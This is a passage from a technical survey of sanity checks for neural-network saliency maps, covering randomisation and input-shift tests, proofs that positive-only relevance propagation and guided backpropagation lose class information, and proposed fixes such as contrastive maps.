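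Adebayo and colleagues have weakened their claim about fully randomised networks. They now say that the map from such a network still looks very similar to the input image. This is a judgment by eye, and a map can resemble the input without matching the original map. Under the revised claim, someone who compared the two maps could see a difference, but someone who saw only the random network's map might still take it for a sensible explanation.

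The correction also casts some doubt on the paper's medical example. Adebayo and colleagues computed guided backpropagation maps of a hand X-ray using a network that estimates bone age, once with its trained weights and once with completely random weights, and described the two maps as virtually indistinguishable. If the code with the bug also produced these maps, the bug may partly explain their similarity.

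The results for Guided Grad-CAM need more caution than those for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM sets the highlighted region and responds to changes in the top layers, so the region must change too. A reviewer of the submitted paper noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical to the guided backpropagation maps, pixel for pixel, even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero and correct maps would have been blank. The failure to respond to the higher layers applies only to the fine detail from guided backpropagation, not to the choice of region.

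Sixt and colleagues name only the two guided methods as affected, so the published results for the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, gradient times input and integrated gradients remain unchanged.

### Object detectors and other replications

Replications on other tasks have given less uniform results than the original experiments. In the study of simulated brain recordings, even the plain gradient failed. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the checks to networks that draw a box around each object in a photograph. A map for such a network can explain either an object's class or the position of one side of its box.

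They tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Starting from the last layers, they randomised a growing share of the weights and compared maps for 15 photographs, using SSIM and a visual checklist. A method lost a point if its map for the random network looked like the output of an edge detector, highlighted only the object in question or contained artifacts such as a checkerboard pattern. It gained a point if the map spread to several objects, changed in texture or changed in the range of its values. The opposite outcome on any of these six items earned the opposite score, so a map without artifacts, for example, gained a point. With a bonus point for any success, the best possible score was 7. Adding SmoothGrad made no difference to the scores:

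| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method, and that EfficientDet-D0 is the most interpretable of the three detectors. But their explanation for guided backpropagation's perfect score of 7 on EfficientDet-D0 suggests a different interpretation. This detector has no ReLUs, which makes guided backpropagation identical to the plain gradient. The score is therefore a result for the plain gradient and does not answer the original criticism of guided backpropagation.

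The maps for Faster R-CNN contained a checkerboard pattern that remained when the weights were random. Because of this pattern, the maps had high SSIM similarity scores even when the pattern had shifted across the image.

The checklist is crude. A map whose values shrink a thousandfold but keep the same pattern gains a point for the change in range, although it would look identical once rescaled for display. The verdicts are also inconsistent. Padmanabhan and colleagues state in one place that all the methods pass the weight test, and elsewhere that Faster R-CNN fails it and that SSD's maps are insensitive to random weights. They acknowledge that they used few images and few methods, and that the failure of these methods is weak evidence that a detector is unexplainable.

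For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues used sonar images of marine debris and a version of SSD built on VGG-16. They gave the objects random classes, added noise to the box positions, and trained the detector until it reached 80% average precision on the training images. All four methods passed, including guided backpropagation, though for some objects the maps differed only in intensity and texture. They suggest running the checks separately for each class, since a method may respond to the labels for one class and hardly at all for another.

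### Shifting the input without changing the function

A year before the randomisation paper, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) ran the reverse experiment in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. Randomisation tests change what the network computes and check whether the map changes too. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues changed only how the input is encoded, kept the computation the same, and checked whether the map also stayed the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

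The construction adds a constant vector m to every image and adjusts the biases of the first layer to cancel it:

x₂ = x₁ + m, b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

Each neuron in the first layer then receives the same value as before, wᵀx₂ + b₂ = wᵀx₁ + b₁, so all later layers and the output are unchanged. The two networks have the same weights, and their gradients are equal at corresponding inputs.

Shifting the inputs can change the map even when the model is adjusted to give the same output. For example, the linear model 2x₁ + x₂ outputs 5 for the input (1, 3), and gradient times input gives the scores (2, 3). Adding (2, −3) to every input changes this one to (3, 0), and the adjusted model, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, still outputs 5. The scores are now (6, 0), so the second feature has gone from the higher score to zero.

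Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, using a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and an accuracy of 98.3%. They first subtracted 1 from every pixel, which shifted the range of values from 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0. Later, they added a checkerboard image instead.

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | same map | same map |
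| Gradient times input | changes | changes |
| Basic LRP rule | changes | changes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | changes | changes |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | same map | changes |
| PatternAttribution | same map | same map |

The methods in the first row depend only on the weights or patterns and on which ReLUs are active, and the shift changes none of these. PatternAttribution also multiplies by patterns estimated from covariances, which don't change when a constant is added to the data. SmoothGrad passes exactly when the method it averages does.

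Integrated gradients depends on the baseline. The black baseline is an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset. Under the uniform shift, this value moves with the data, so the difference between each image and the baseline stays the same. Under the checkerboard shift, the baseline is still a single uniform colour while every photograph now contains a checkerboard, so the checkerboard appears in the map.

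How serious these failures are depends on what the user knows. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so a zero baseline compares the digit with a black picture in one case and a white picture in the other. Because the comparisons differ, the maps may reasonably differ too. If the user shifts the baseline together with the images, integrated gradients gives the same map for any m. Gradient times input and basic LRP have a fixed reference of zero, so a user who does not know how the images were encoded cannot tell what the scores are relative to. One reviewer of the randomisation paper saw this special treatment of zero as the main reason to avoid methods that multiply by the input.

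Guided backpropagation passes this test but fails the weight randomisation test, so the two tests detect different faults. A method that returned the same blank map for every network would get the same two results.

Kindermans and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit the weakness deliberately. To make gradient times input produce a chosen map s for one particular image x, it is enough to set

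m = s / (∂S/∂x) − x

since multiplying the shifted image x + m by the gradient gives s. They drew a cat by hand, used it as s, and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The network classified the digit as before, and the explanation showed a cat. Integrated gradients with either baseline and the basic LRP rule showed the cat as well, while PatternAttribution did not.

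Kindermans and colleagues recommend normalising the data before computing the maps, for example by subtracting the average image, which would undo any constant shift. They warn that this would not help against other transformations. A comparable distortion in the explanation of a speech or text model would be much harder to spot than a cat in the explanation of a digit.

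## Proof that positive-only propagation loses the last layers and the class

When Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16, most LRP rules still gave nearly the same maps. Part of the explanation is a theorem about matrices. A propagation rule assigns a matrix Z to each layer. Every column belongs to one neuron in the layer above and lists the shares of its relevance that go to the neurons below. If Z₁ is the matrix nearest the pixels and Zₙ the one nearest the output, then

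map = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ × v

where v has the class's logit in one position and zeros elsewhere. The matrices depend on the photograph, because the shares depend on the activations, but they are the same for every class. The choice of class enters only through v. Under the positive-only rule, no entry in any of these matrices is negative.

### The shrinking cone

The theorem concerns an endless sequence of non-negative matrices A₁, A₂, A₃, … that approaches a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles to each other, the product approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector c:

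A₁A₂A₃… = cγᵀ

Multiplying this matrix by any v gives c times the number γᵀv. The vector v that enters at the top can therefore change only the overall size or sign of the map, leaving the proportions between pixels the same. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which removes the change in size.

The columns of A₁ are vectors with no negative coordinates, and together they span a cone. Each column of A₁A₂ is a sum of these vectors with non-negative weights, so it lies inside that cone, and each further matrix gives a cone inside the previous one. Sixt and colleagues track the cosine of the widest angle between two columns. This cosine never falls as layers are added and never exceeds 1, so it converges. If it converged to a value below 1, infinitely many of the later matrices would each have to raise it by at least a fixed factor, which would push it past 1. The cosine must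 therefore converge to 1, unless the limit matrix is of the excluded kind.

Suppose that every layer has the same matrix, with columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), and that two classes each send one unit of relevance into a different neuron at the top. Their maps are the two columns of the product:

| Layers | Map for the first class | Map for the second class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.300, 0.700 | 0.500 |
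| 2 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.450, 0.550 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.650, 0.350 | 0.525, 0.475 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.563, 0.438 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.599, 0.401 | 0.001 |

The gap between the two classes' maps halves at every layer, and both maps approach (0.6, 0.4). With one or two layers, the maps give more relevance to different pixels, but from the third layer on, both give more to the first pixel.

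The factor of one half is the difference between the columns' first entries, 0.8 − 0.3. In general, if the columns are (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q), each layer multiplies the gap by p − q. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so the gap shrinks unless the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are excluded because they are at right angles.

We can also see this using probability theory. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes the positive-only rule, which it calls excitation backpropagation, as a random walk from the output down through the network. A neuron's relevance is the probability that the walk passes through it. After enough steps, the walk's position hardly depends on where it started.

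Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues multiplied random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. When all entries were non-negative, the product's columns became indistinguishable at the computer's precision after seven multiplications, even with half the entries set to zero.

According to the paper, dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron below, satisfy the theorem's conditions. Convolutional layers are a harder case because two neurons far apart on a feature map share no inputs, so their columns are orthogonal. Relevance therefore converges first among the channels at each location, then more slowly across the image as overlapping filters mix neighbouring locations. The theorem gives a reason to expect a collapse in convolutional networks, but experiments are needed to show how complete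 it is.

### Which other methods collapse

The theorem applies to deep Taylor decomposition because all of its rules keep relevance non-negative. It does not apply to the alpha-beta rule with β above zero, which produces negative entries, or to the two pattern methods.

PatternNet collapses for a different reason. It replaces a neuron's weights w with a pattern proportional to Cw, where C is the covariance matrix of the neuron's inputs. Computing a pattern amounts to one step of power iteration, in which repeated multiplication by C turns a vector toward the direction in which the inputs vary most. For example, the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but if the inputs are independent with variances 9 and 1, their patterns are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), only 13 degrees apart. In almost every pattern matrix of VGG-16, the largest singular value was more than six times the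 second largest, so a single direction dominated. Sixt and colleagues add that this may be desirable in PatternNet, which is designed to recover the signal in the data.

PatternAttribution multiplies patterns and weights entry by entry. Known results about such products were not enough for a proof, so the case against the method rests on measurements. The largest singular value stood out more in these products than in the plain weights, and in some layers the dominant directions of neighbouring matrices lined up, which strengthens the effect. The paper acknowledges that it measured only one set of patterns for one network.

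The gradient is also a product of matrices, but their entries have both signs, so the cone argument does not apply. For example, a matrix with columns (1, 1) and (−1, 1) rotates every vector by 45 degrees and stretches it. Two perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular through any number of such layers. The basic LRP rule equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, so the cone argument does not apply to it either.

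When the matrices have negative entries, collapse is no longer guaranteed, but it can still happen, because repeated multiplication by a single signed matrix usually also pulls vectors toward one direction. Researchers therefore need to measure in each network whether a signed method keeps information about the upper layers.

DeepLIFT lets its positive and negative parts affect each other. Without this exchange, they would form two separate matrix chains, and both would converge. The positive chain would contain only non-negative matrices. The negative chain would contain only non-positive matrices, but the product of any two of these is non-negative. The ablation of DeepLIFT tested this prediction.

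### How complete the collapse is in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. The small network had four convolutional and two dense layers. For each of 200 validation images, they sent five random vectors, instead of a logit, backward from a chosen layer and calculated the cosine similarity between the results at every layer below. A value of 1 means the two results point in the same direction.

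All the modified backpropagation methods except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule reached at least 0.99. The positive-only rule, PatternNet and the altered DeepLIFT converged fastest, while PatternAttribution took more layers. Convergence required little depth, as the median for the positive-only rule exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The alpha-beta rule also converged at its usual setting of α = 2, β = 1, despite its negative entries. At α = 5, β = 4 it converged less on VGG-16, but its maps became noisy.

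In convolutional layers, this measure compares the channels at one location at a time. A value near 1 means the upper layers can no longer change the mix of channels at that location, but they might still make one part of the saliency map brighter than another. Two other experiments compared whole maps.

In the first, the researchers explained each image once for its true class and once for a random class, and compared the two maps by SSIM. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. Even a faithful method should produce somewhat similar maps, since two classes share every layer except the last. For one picture, the positive-only rule on VGG-16 gave maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" that looked identical. After rescaling, their difference had an L1 norm, a measure based on absolute values, of 0.000371.

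The second experiment, the weight randomisation test, separated the methods into the same two groups. For the converging group, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the researchers randomised some of the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes inverted the map's sign, which fits the theorem that the top layers can change only the map's scale and sign. The researchers counted an inverted map as a match.

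The random-class result is the stronger evidence against these methods because it uses an intact network. A person who asks why VGG-16 scored "Persian cat" above "King Charles Spaniel" gets the same saliency map for both classes.

Gu, Yang and Tresp had noticed this two years earlier in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). They applied the positive-only rule to all layers but the first of AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The maps for a photograph's three most likely classes were almost identical, and a map for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred looked nearly the same. They attributed the similarity to the pattern of active ReLUs and the positions of the maxima in the pooling layers, which don't depend on the class being explained.

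Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation, and the small network from the earlier sections supports them. The same ReLUs are active for logits A and B, yet the basic rule gives (6, −1) for one and (6, 1) for the other.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that class insensitivity went largely unnoticed because the standard image collections mostly show one object per picture, and because it is easy to blame an odd map on the network. They acknowledge that it may do little harm in some uses, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where other researchers had applied the positive-only rule. Local features are informative in that task, and a scan contains little evidence for a competing class.

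### Subtracting the map of another class

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which subtracts a second map from the first and keeps what is positive:

contrastive map = max(0, R − R_other)

Here R is the positive-only map for the class. To compute R_other, one either spreads the same logit evenly over all other classes or reverses the signs of the class's weights in the last layer.

In the small network, the map for A is (4, 1). Starting from B with the same relevance of 5 gives (3.57, 1.43), so the contrastive map for A is (0.43, 0). The same calculation for B gives (0, 0.6). The subtraction shows that x₂ favours B over A. But x₁ gets zero relevance in B's contrastive map, although it contributes most of B's logit under either rule. A contrastive map explains why the network scored one class higher than the others, and omits evidence that the classes share.

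On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, ordinary positive-only maps marked both animals for either class, while the contrastive maps marked the animal that matched the class. Gu and colleagues also explained eight hidden neurons that were active for a picture of a toyshop. The neurons' ordinary maps were nearly the same, but their contrastive maps picked out different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a monkey. When the researchers covered the patch that a neuron's contrastive map marked most strongly, that neuron's activation usually fell the most. The small differences between collapsed maps can therefore contain information about the class or neuron being explained.

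A test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images gave a weaker result. The researchers covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch of each image at the map's highest point and measured how far the true class's score fell. On VGG-16 the average drop was 0.37 for ordinary LRP and 0.38 to 0.39 for the two contrastive versions. Guided backpropagation, which is insensitive to the class, did best, with a drop of 0.45. Finding the main object is usually enough to succeed in this test.

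Zhang and colleagues had introduced the idea for excitation backpropagation, reversing the signs of the last layer's weights. Because propagation is linear, they could subtract at the top and send the difference down in a single pass. They tested it with a pointing game, in which a map succeeds if its highest point lies on an object of the named class. The table gives the percentage of successes on difficult photographs, in which the object is small and at least one object of another class is present:

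| Map | VOC 2007, VGG-16 | VOC 2007, GoogLeNet | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 42.6 | 42.6 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Plain gradient | 56.8 | 61.4 | 30.7 | 36.3 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 55.1 | 60.4 | 32.5 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive version | 66.8 | 72.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 |

Contrast raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points in every column. But on ImageNet photographs with one dominant object, it raised the error in drawing a box around the object from 38.7% to 57.0%, because the contrastive map usually covers only the object's most distinctive part.

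Sixt and colleagues reply that neither repair removes the convergence. Both change what enters at the top, but the layers below still shrink the difference. In the ten-layer example above, subtracting one class's map from the other's leaves about a thousandth of the relevance, which is visible only after rescaling. They also predict that contrastive excitation backpropagation would lose the class again in a network with more fully connected layers. VGG-16 has three of these, and contrast still helped there, so the loss is slower than this prediction might suggest. But the maps in that test stopped at an intermediate layer, and the test checked only whether each map's highest point fell on the right object.

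### Letting the classes compete for pixels

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, computed a gradient-times-input map for every class and compared the classes' scores at each pixel. The explained class keeps a positive score only if no other class has a higher one there, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. The method sets every other pixel to zero.

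With random weights, each of k classes is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel, so Gupta and Arora estimate that a pixel becomes zero with probability 1 − 1/k. Their estimate counts only the highest score; if the lowest is included, about 2 pixels in 1,000 stay nonzero for a network with 1,000 classes. When they reinitialised any one layer of VGG-19, the map did go almost blank, while the trained network's map was similar in quality to ordinary gradient times input.

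Competition between the classes' maps passes the randomisation test almost by construction, since it would empty a set of pure noise maps just as well. But it does use how much the same pixel supports the other classes, which a single map leaves out.

Gupta and Arora also applied competition to LRP, but it cannot fix a collapsed rule. If the maps of all classes have the same proportions and differ only in their totals, the class with the largest logit has the highest score at every pixel. That class keeps its whole map, and every other class gets a blank one. This already happens in the small network, where B's positive-only map of (5, 2) is larger than A's (4, 1) at both inputs, so A's map becomes blank and B's stays the same.

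### Composite rules and later replies

LRP's developers had also seen the problem. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019), Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues wrote that rules applied uniformly to a whole network are "not, or hardly class discriminative". They recommended a version of composite LRP that keeps the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers. When they explained VGG-16's "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" outputs for the same photograph, the composite maps marked a different animal for each class.

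They also measured the share of positive relevance inside the box around the object, multiplied by the ratio of image size to box size, so a map that spreads relevance evenly scores 1. They first checked that covering the object lowered the class's logit more than covering the background did, so that a good score would plausibly reflect what the network used.

| Rule | PASCAL VOC 2007, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
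|---|---|---|
| Composite (α = 2, even spread in the first layer) | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Basic | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| Positive-only | 1.49 | 1.61 |

The positive-only rule performed better than the basic rule on ImageNet, where each image has one labelled class, but clearly worse on PASCAL VOC, where an image can contain several classes. This would be expected if the positive-only rule finds objects regardless of class, but the two networks also differ in depth, which affects the noise in the basic rule's maps.

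According to Sixt and colleagues, composite LRP restores only part of the lost information. On VGG-16, randomizing the upper weights does change its maps, because the basic rule carries signed information through the dense layers. Convergence begins where the alpha-beta rule takes over. The upper layers can then brighten or darken a region, but they cannot change which details the map highlights within it. On ResNet-50, composite LRP still converged globally. That network has only one dense layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few filters mix information from the whole image.

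*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* later tested attribution methods on grids of photographs from different classes. Composite LRP located the right photograph well on both networks, even with the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers. This fits the division between regions and details, because choosing one photograph from a grid requires only that the right region be brighter. The paper also warns that LRP can give very different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

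LRP's developers have disputed what a failed randomisation test proves. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same under such a test, because strong activations below the randomised layers remain strong. Their argument does not apply to the random-class experiment, which leaves the weights unchanged.

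Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, treat the low sensitivity as a kind of robustness. They proved that the bounds on the size of alpha-beta scores do not depend on the size of the weights. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by ten leaves the shares of relevance unchanged but makes the gradient ten times larger. Under the positive-only rule, total relevance can never exceed the amount at the top. They offer these bounds as the explanation for the weak response to weight randomisation. But a bound on size does not determine which pixels receive the relevance, so two maps with the same total can mark opposite corners of a photograph. With α = 2 and β = 1, the bound on positive relevance after 16 layers is also about two billion times the starting amount, so it constrains the map very little.

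Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) most directly challenge the theorem as an explanation in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They point out that the theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, which behaves much like the positive-only rule but is not a product of non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues had themselves described guided backpropagation's failure as a different one. Zheng, Sang and Xu instead propose that all these methods discard negative terms during the backward pass, which pulls the map toward the input image even when the weights are random.

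Zheng and colleagues tested the two accounts on VGG-16 by deleting weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them. In one dense layer, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the input neurons. The maps lost much of their content, which would not have happened if the collapse were complete.

The experiment shows that the collapse in VGG-16 is incomplete, but it is weaker evidence against the theorem. This is because deleting nearly all of a layer's inputs lets relevance reach only a few locations in the convolutional layers below, and Sixt and colleagues had found that relevance spreads slowly between locations in those layers.

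## Proofs about guided backpropagation and about the methods that pass

The rank-one theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, which Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had already explained differently in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They proved that in a network with random weights, the method approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class the user picks.

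### Why guided backpropagation recovers the image

The proof concerns a network with one convolutional layer of N filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that outputs the logits. All weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation c. Each filter wᵢ slides over the image and meets small patches yⱼ. At patch j, the guided backpropagation map for a class is

Σᵢ max(0, vᵢⱼ) × wᵢ × [wᵢ · yⱼ > 0]

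where vᵢⱼ is the weight from filter i at that patch to the class's logit, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The argument then runs as follows.

1. With many filters, the sum is close to N times its average term.
2. The weights v and w are independent, so this average is a product of two averages. The average of max(0, v) is c/√(2π), the same positive number for every class.
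3. The filters that respond to a patch all point to the patch's side. Random filters favour no direction, so their sideways parts cancel, and their average points along the patch: c/√(2π) × yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖.
4. Putting the patches back in their places and adding the overlaps gives the image, if all patches have the same length ‖yⱼ‖.

The plain gradient uses v, which averages to zero, instead of max(0, v), so only noise remains. DeconvNet lacks the bracket, so its average filter is zero and it also gives noise.

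A patch of two pixels, (2, 1), shows how guided backpropagation can produce the same direction for two opposite classes. Eight filters of length 1 point in directions 45 degrees apart, and four of them respond to the patch: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Class A gives these four the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, and class B gives them the opposite weights, so the gradients are also opposite, (1, 0.41) for A and (−1, −0.41) for B. Guided backpropagation adds only the filters with positive weights, which gives (1.71, 0.71) for A and (0.71, 0.29) for B. Both point in the same direction, about 4 degrees away from the patch. With four active filters, this match depends on the choice of weights, but with hundreds, almost any random half of them has nearly the same average direction.

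Real photographs violate the assumption in step 4 because a patch of bright sky is a much longer vector than a patch of shadow. The map then exaggerates the dark areas, but it still does not depend on the class.

Small filters matter because the number of filters needed grows with filter size. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, about a thousand are enough for an error of 0.1. In a fully connected network, every neuron takes the whole image as input, so recovery requires far more neurons. Nie and colleagues shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels for their fully connected network, but its 70,000 neurons still produced a worse copy than 64 convolutional filters produced of the full-size image.

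DeconvNet also recovers the image when the network has a max-pooling layer. Max-pooling usually selects active neurons, so the recorded positions replace most of the forward ReLU mask that DeconvNet omits. They don't match the mask exactly, which may explain the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet maps.

The proof assumes random filters, so it does not apply directly to trained ones. Trained filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so image patches without edges activate few of them and disappear from the map. Nie and colleagues therefore call the map of a trained network a partial recovery of the image. To explain why the map stays the same for every class, they plotted histograms of the weights entering two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. The histograms were nearly identical, and they inferred that backpropagating from either neuron would produce nearly the same map.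 This does not follow, because two neurons with identical histograms can weight their inputs differently, as (1, −1) and (−1, 1) do.

The evidence for trained networks is therefore experimental. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two random classes. The two maps differed much more for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, whether VGG-16 had trained or random weights. They also loaded the trained weights from the bottom layer upward. Guided backpropagation's maps showed less of the background as they loaded the convolutional layers, then hardly changed as they loaded the dense layers, which combine features into classes.

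Another of their tests is less convincing. They made an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda that led VGG-16 to classify it as a "busby", and only the gradient map changed much. But Smilkov and colleagues had found that gradients vary widely under imperceptible changes, so the difference in the map need not reflect the new class.

### Extending the result to relevance propagation

Zheng and colleagues grouped guided backpropagation with three other methods that discard terms on the way back. They call a rule a negative filtering rule if discarding the terms increases the inner product between the backward signal and the activations of the layer it reaches. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so removing negative terms has this effect. The methods differ in what they discard:

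- guided backpropagation: negative signals at each ReLU
- RectGrad, a method from 2019: the signal of any neuron whose activation times signal falls below a threshold
- positive-only LRP and deep Taylor decomposition: negative weights

The positive-only rule fits this description only roughly. It rescales each neuron's relevance by a separate factor, but Zheng and colleagues replace these factors with one constant per layer. In the small network from the earlier sections, their version divides logit A's relevance in the ratio 6 to 1, while the actual rule divides it 4 to 1.

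Their main theorem is that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough neurons, every negative filtering rule gives a map approximately proportional to the input. The theorem holds for any weight distribution, Gaussian or not, that has mean zero and is isotropic, meaning that a neuron's weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction.

Deeper networks need another theorem because, after one filtered layer, the backward signal depends on the activations, so the proof can no longer multiply two separate averages, as in step 2. Zheng and colleagues instead assume that a layer's weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other. A backward signal proportional to the activations then produces a map closer to the input than a random signal does, so alignment in one layer helps alignment in the next. The theorem compares only a perfectly aligned signal with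 a random one and doesn't quantify how closely a deep network's map matches the image.

They measured this on VGG-16 by replacing the gradient with a filtering rule, starting at the top layer and working down. The cosine similarity between map and image rose as they applied the rule to more layers. The similarity was higher with random weights than with trained weights, whose vectors overlap more and vary more in length.

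Zheng and colleagues also tested predictions they considered new. Weights spread evenly over a ring are isotropic but not Gaussian, and they aligned the maps with the image about as well as Gaussian weights did. Weights with each entry drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 are not isotropic, and they did much worse. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against the earlier theory by Nie and colleagues, but that theory proved only that Gaussian weights are sufficient, so success with other weights does not contradict it. The lack of isotropy alone also does not easily explain the poor result for uniform weights. A filter with 27 or more independent uniform weights responds to most patches almost as a Gaussian filter would, so the average active filter should still point roughly along the patch.

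Binder and colleagues proposed that maps survive randomisation because large activations dominate. Zheng and colleagues tested this by propagating back from only the largest tenth of a layer's activations, then from only the smallest tenth of the nonzero ones. The two sets of maps differed when propagation started from low layers but became the same when it started from high layers, so large activations are not necessary for the effect.

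### Reading the maps as input information

Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps display the input information the model uses in its decision, rather than scoring pixels by importance. If so, a map should look like the image, and randomising the upper layers should leave the map largely intact.

They applied the idea by comparing maps from successive layers. In the maps for a photograph of a loupe that the network misclassified as a tub, colour and background faded through the layers while a drain-like shape and a human figure became prominent. They also rescaled guided backpropagation maps to the range of pixel values, fed them back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and measured how much the evidence for the class changed. The results formed two clusters, and images whose maps preserved the evidence were more often classified correctly.

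The same measure split four backdoor attacks into two groups. In a backdoor attack, an attacker trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever a hidden trigger is present. The maps highlighted the trigger in all four attacks. For BadNet and Dynamic, the map alone preserved most of the evidence for the attacker's class. For InputAware and WaNet it did not, which suggests that those triggers work only together with the rest of the image.

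The main criticism still holds under this reading, since a user who asks why the network chose one class over another gets nearly the same map for both. The phrase "used in its decision" is also too strong. Information can pass through active neurons without affecting the difference between two classes, and a random network lets almost the whole image through without having learned any decision. The reading does support a more modest use of the maps. They can indicate what the lower layers discard, and feeding them back gives a result that can be checked on the model itself. But even that result has a simpler explanation, because images that survive being reduced to their edges may just be easier to classify.

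### Changing the gradient without changing the probabilities

The plain gradient passes randomisation tests on photographs because its map changes with the weights. But part of that map may have nothing to do with the classification, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by

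pₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

In the small network, adding g = −3x₁ + x₂ to both logits erases the map for A:

| At the input (2, 1) | Original network | With g added |
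|---|---|---|
| Logits A, B | 5, 7 | 0, 2 |
| Probabilities | 12%, 88% | 12%, 88% |
| Gradient of A | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient of B | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |

Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline also produce blank maps for A. Training does not prevent this, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. Any component common to all the logits comes from the architecture, the initial weights and any extra penalties.

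Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this problem, because the gradient of B − A is (0, 2) in both networks. Explaining the logarithm of A's probability also works and gives (0, −1.76) in both. But both methods give x₁ a score of zero, because it raises both logits equally. The contrastive maps for relevance propagation omit shared evidence in the same way.

Srinivas and Fleuret warn that gradients of the loss have a different weakness. Adding a rapidly oscillating wave of height 0.001 to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient enormously. When the network is confident, the true loss gradient is also close to zero, so noise can dominate it.

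Logit gradients often look sensible even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that this happens because a classifier also models the distribution of images, without being trained to. One can treat exp(Sₖ(x)) as proportional to the probability density of image x within class k. The logit's gradient then points toward images more typical of the class, and the map looks sensible to the extent that this implicit density resembles the real one.

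They tested the hypothesis with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. They trained one version to improve the implicit density (by score matching), one to worsen it, and one with a penalty on large gradients. To check the densities, they generated images by following each network's gradients and tested whether a separate classifier could recognise them.

| Network | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
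|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Density worsened | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Density improved | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

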